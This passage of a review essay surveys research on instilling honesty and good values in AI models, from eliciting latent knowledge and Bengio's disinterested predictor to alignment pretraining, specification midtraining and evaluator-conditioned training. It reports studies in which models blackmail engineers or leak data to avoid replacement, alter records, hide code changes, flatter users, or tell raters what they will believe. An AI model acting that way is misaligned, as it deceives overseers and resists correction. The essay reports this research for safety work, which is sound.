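This is a two-part code in which human judgement sets the lengths. Suppose a railway has only run diesel trains and wants to predict delays after it switches to electric ones. The note "diesel engines start badly in the cold" might take 10 bits and leave 60 bits to encode last winter's delays. "Trains run late in January" fits slightly better, leaving 58 bits, but takes 14 because people find it odd that the calendar should delay a train. The first note has the shorter total, 70 bits against 72, and it correctly implies that the electric trains will be delayed less next January.

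Each network in this scheme is used only on the kind of case it was trained on, so the scheme doesn't rely on networks generalizing to new kinds. But a note that one person can read and use gives only human-level predictions, so Christiano hoped that AI assistance would let people judge much longer notes. A network could also imitate human judgements to serve a goal of its own, which is the problem the better prior was meant to solve.

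### Reporting what a model knows

A system with an excellent model of the world might still not tell us what it knows. In 2021, Christiano and two colleagues gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the task of getting it to do so, where "latent" means that the questioner cannot observe the answer. An honest model follows the rule "say what is true" as far as its knowledge allows, while a simulator follows the rule "say what the rater will believe".

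In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two results about models that earn the best possible score. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern the model can learn, every such model is a simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided it does not favor some top-scoring models over others. They give the example of a model that learns to judge computer code from engineers' correct labels and is later given code with bugs too subtle for those engineers to find.

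That last condition matters here because a safety-relevant prior departs from indifference. The theorem does not rule out a solution that relies on such a prior, but it shows that correct feedback on behaviour cannot replace one. It also assumes that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so the real problem may be harder.

Developers could also train on something other than behaviour. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, is working on ways to use a network's weights and the course of its training to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic. Developers could then train the network to lower that estimate without having seen the catastrophe. However, an ARC researcher describing the plan says it also needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour, and that the organisation has recently spent very little time on this. The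 researcher suspects that developers could use the same tools to train a model either to make the world good or to make its user think the world is good.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the non-profit LawZero to develop a predictor that has no goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design:

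1. Software turns most text into records of who said what. "The bridge is safe", on a council's website, becomes "the council's website stated on 3 May that the bridge is safe". Only things like measurements, proofs and program outputs count as facts.
2. For each recorded claim, the system adds an unobserved variable, here "the bridge is safe", and uses its probability to help explain the records.
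3. Training moves the predictor towards the Bayesian answer for a fixed dataset. It never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody uses it.
4. Users ask about the unobserved variable, and separate code withholds any answer that the predictor rates as too likely to cause harm.

Bengio explained the appeal of the Bayesian answer in an earlier talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*. A robot faces two doors, and two theories fit everything it has seen. Under one theory, the left door kills people and the right door leads to cake. Under the other, the left door leads to cake and the right door leads to nothing. If the theories are equally likely, a robot that adopts one at random and goes for the cake has a 25 per cent chance of killing people. A robot that takes both theories into account chooses the right door, because nobody dies there under either theory.

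Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to non-agentic systems like Bengio's. His team's answer relies on compression. Suppose an engineer's report, a closure notice and photographs all indicate that a bridge has cracked. A real crack would explain all three more briefly than a separate theory about each author. The argument is plausible when the sources have independent reasons to be right. When they all share a mistake, "people believe it" may explain the records at least as well as "it is true". Bengio and colleagues treat the advantage of factual explanations as an assumption that needs to be tested experimentally.

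The main safety result is a bound:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, with each possible predictor weighted by its probability before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

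Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If a plot needed 30 underestimates of danger, each with an independent 10 per cent chance, the probability of all 30 would be 10⁻³⁰. But random networks tend to compute functions with short descriptions, so their errors need not be independent. One short rule, such as "whatever this laboratory does is harmless", could produce all 30 at once. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a prediction for its consequences, which removes one reason for harmful errors to be correlated with success. Withholding that reward is a sensible precaution, but nobody has measured C or R for a working system.

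The paper specifies what the software in step 1 must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm. Its guarantee does not cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, or the safety of agents that others build around the predictor. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks risky actions by other AI systems.

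### Prosocial drives in the reward function

A prosocial reward could be one line of code: reward = success at the task + w × other people's wellbeing. But the function that measures wellbeing is hard to write. If it counts smiles, the system gets as much reward for making people smile as for helping them, and it can raise its average by avoiding sad people. The designer also has to choose w, and a value that works in a small test may be far too low when the task offers a very large reward.

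The brain presumably contains a better version of this prosocial reward function. Mineault and colleagues suggest inferring it, but they describe many of the safety proposals they review as embryonic. Even if somebody wrote down a candidate, it would be hard to test, because a reward function produces behavior only in combination with a learner and its history of experience. They point out that identical twins can have very different lives. Similarly, a drive that made simulated agents share food might produce different behavior in a system that can read, bargain and deceive. No prosocial reward function has yet passed a test in such a system, and the proposals are not detailed enough to establish what passing would require.

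### Text about AI before post-training

Pretraining gives a language model expectations about how AI systems behave, many of them from science fiction and articles about AI risk. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether changing that text changes the model. It compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text from which documents about AI had been removed, using a blocklist that flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

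Each model then had to choose between two actions in thousands of situations, split into two sets of questions. In one situation, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI designing it. The artificial documents described situations like those in the first set, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The second set came from textbooks, and no documents matched it.

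| Text before post-training | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and it worked on the second set of questions too. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of training, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model. Average performance on seven tests of ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

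All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers. When the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

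The effects are large, but choosing between two written options is very different from acting well over a long task. These two-option questions mostly measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would do. Whether the model does the same depends on the extent to which it represents itself as that assistant.

### Principles and the reasons for them

Developers can also teach a model which principle its training examples are meant to illustrate. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of a small model on documents explaining a set of preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by a belief in affordability, and the other's by a fondness for American culture. Both copies were then trained on the same conversations expressing those preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport,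 while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

This is the clearest demonstration that a designer can specify a prior in words. The cheese conversations were consistent with both values, and the documents determined which one the model adopted. The documents alone had a weaker effect.

Li and colleagues then tried a more serious case, agentic misalignment. In these tests, a model works as an email agent in a fictional company, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The researchers wrote a specification about self-preservation, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas of impermanence, and trained models on 41 million tokens of documents discussing it. After that, they trained the models only on short conversations in which an assistant follows the specification.

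| Model | No alignment training | Conversations with written reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The figures are rates of harmful conduct. Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero without the documents when it was trained on far more conversations, so the documents may mainly make training more efficient. The specification's content also mattered. After training on five bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify harm. Adding explanations of the rules reduced the rate of such reasoning from 20 to 2 per cent, while adding detailed sub-rules to the same total length reduced it to 12 per cent.

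*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings at Anthropic. Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in these tests. The researchers concluded that the models' safety training, nearly all of it ordinary chat, had not covered work with tools, so the models acted the way pretraining had taught them to expect an AI to act in a dramatic story. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers compared several kinds of extra training, using three tests that tempt the model to commit blackmail or sabotage, or to frame somebody for a crime.

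| Extra training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned conduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar temptations, which the assistant resists | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the assistant explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

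The advice data are the most informative because they differ so much from the test. In them, the user faces the dilemma, and the assistant has no tools and only gives advice. The rate depended heavily on the quality of the answers, and was 19 per cent without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution.

Training a model on examples similar to a test can make its test results misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero after it trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues found that improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning.

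Two later results limit how far to trust this approach. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) taught models a whole set of rules through documents but covered only some of those rules in post-training, and the models did not strongly apply the others. This is evidence against the hope that documents can fill gaps in post-training. Anthropic's follow-up to its original blackmail study explored a wider range of simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, so progress on a known test had not removed related kinds of misconduct.

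### Telling the model who is grading

If a model learns to please its grader, developers might be able to use that tendency. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a description of the evaluator to every training example. When the model is in use, they give it a description of a stricter evaluator than any in training and hope that it will meet that evaluator's standards.

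In one experiment, a model checked a user's answers to single-digit addition problems. If the user's answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 in training. The prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time, it described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. The model agreed with wrong answers 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without descriptions. Shuffling the descriptions so that they no longer matched the rewards gave a rate of 47.6 per cent, so the extra text alone did not help.

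Of the nine training runs behind that average, six learned to use the description and three stayed about as sycophantic as before. The test was also easier than the situation it represents, because whenever s was below 1, training already gave the model more reward for correcting the user.

The second experiment had no such examples. The researchers trained a model only on politically slanted answers, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for unbiased ones. An automatic judge rated 64.8 per cent of pairs of answers as even-handed, against 49.8 per cent without labels. The model had scored 82.0 per cent before any slanted training, so the labels recovered less than half of the loss.

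The method uses a model's tendency to simulate its evaluator. A model that simulates an evaluator who knows everything the model knows and rewards only truth would give honest answers. But no such evaluator exists, and a capable model might recognise that the description is fictional and keep answering for the grader it expects.

### Making an unwanted solution more complex

The methods so far change what a model is told or rewarded for. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) instead changes the proportions of different examples in the training data. It uses the theory in which a Bayesian learner prefers solutions with lower effective complexity k. If two solutions fit the data equally well, raising the k of one should push the learner towards the other.

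Their test uses strings of brackets, which a small transformer has to label as correct or incorrect. "Every bracket closes properly" and "there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets" both fit the training data, because the researchers left out strings like ))((, on which the two rules disagree. They had a collection of trained models, some following each rule, and proceeded as follows:

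1. For each training string, they estimated how much adding more of it would change k at each solution.
2. They looked for strings with very different effects on the two solutions.
3. They generated more strings of that kind, added them to the data and trained 100 new models.

In linear form, the calculation is Δh = χ⁺Δμ, where Δh is the change to make in the data, χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, the table of effects from step 1, and Δμ is the desired change in the two solutions. A pseudoinverse is the nearest thing to an inverse for a table that isn't square.

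Some of the most useful strings were correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject these strings, but adding them to the training data made the proper-closing rule more complex. All 100 models trained on the new data learned to count brackets, and average accuracy on the omitted strings fell from 31.0 to 0.4 per cent. Adding a different set of strings raised average accuracy to 49.7 per cent.

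Adding examples on which two rules agree can change which rule a network learns, even though those examples don't show which rule is right. This suggests that developers might find checkable questions that make the rule "say what the rater will believe" harder for the network to implement, without having to label any questions whose answers they can't check.

Wang and Murfet expected the second set of strings to make counting more complex. Instead, it made both rules simpler, and it worked because it simplified proper closing more than counting. They suspect that their changes were too large for a linear approximation. Measuring the effects also required models that already followed each rule. For honesty, that would mean a model known to be honest on questions that can't be checked, and a developer who had one would already have solved most of the problem.

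### Comparing the methods

| Where the specification goes | What people write down | What the learner needs first | Evidence on unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prior | A readable note and many human judgements | Enough language to imitate the judgements | Theoretical argument |
| Bayesian predictor | Rules for separating facts from claims, and a limit on harm | Enough language to represent facts and harms | Theoretical argument |
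| Reward function | Perhaps a few lines of code | A way to detect other people's wellbeing | No tested design |
| Pretraining text | Situations and instructions for generating documents | Nothing, since the concepts can form during training | Misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6% on questions without matching documents |
| Principles and reasons | A specification or constitution | Concepts of the values it mentions | Training on conversations improved conduct in simulated workplaces |
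| Evaluator descriptions | A short label for each example | A concept of a better evaluator | Wrong agreement fell from 47.9% to 21.6%, with three failures in nine runs |
| Proportions of training data | A rule for generating extra examples | Nothing, but researchers need models of both solutions | Accuracy on omitted strings rose from 31.0% to 49.7% |

People wrote very little of the training text. A language model generated Li and colleagues' 41 million tokens by expanding a much shorter specification. For anyone who already has that model, the description only has to include the specification and the instructions for expanding it, provided another sample of documents would work equally well. Tice and colleagues' documents depended on existing models in the same way.

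Training on principles provides the best evidence on realistic conduct, but it also relies most heavily on concepts the model already has. Its tests have clear right answers because blackmail is easy to recognise. A closer test for honesty would use questions whose answers the researchers know but the raters do not. Researchers could give two copies of a model different explanations of the same approved answers, one based on truth and the other on approval, and then train both copies on those answers. If the copies then differed on questions that the raters get wrong, the cheese result would extend to honesty, the case that matters most here.
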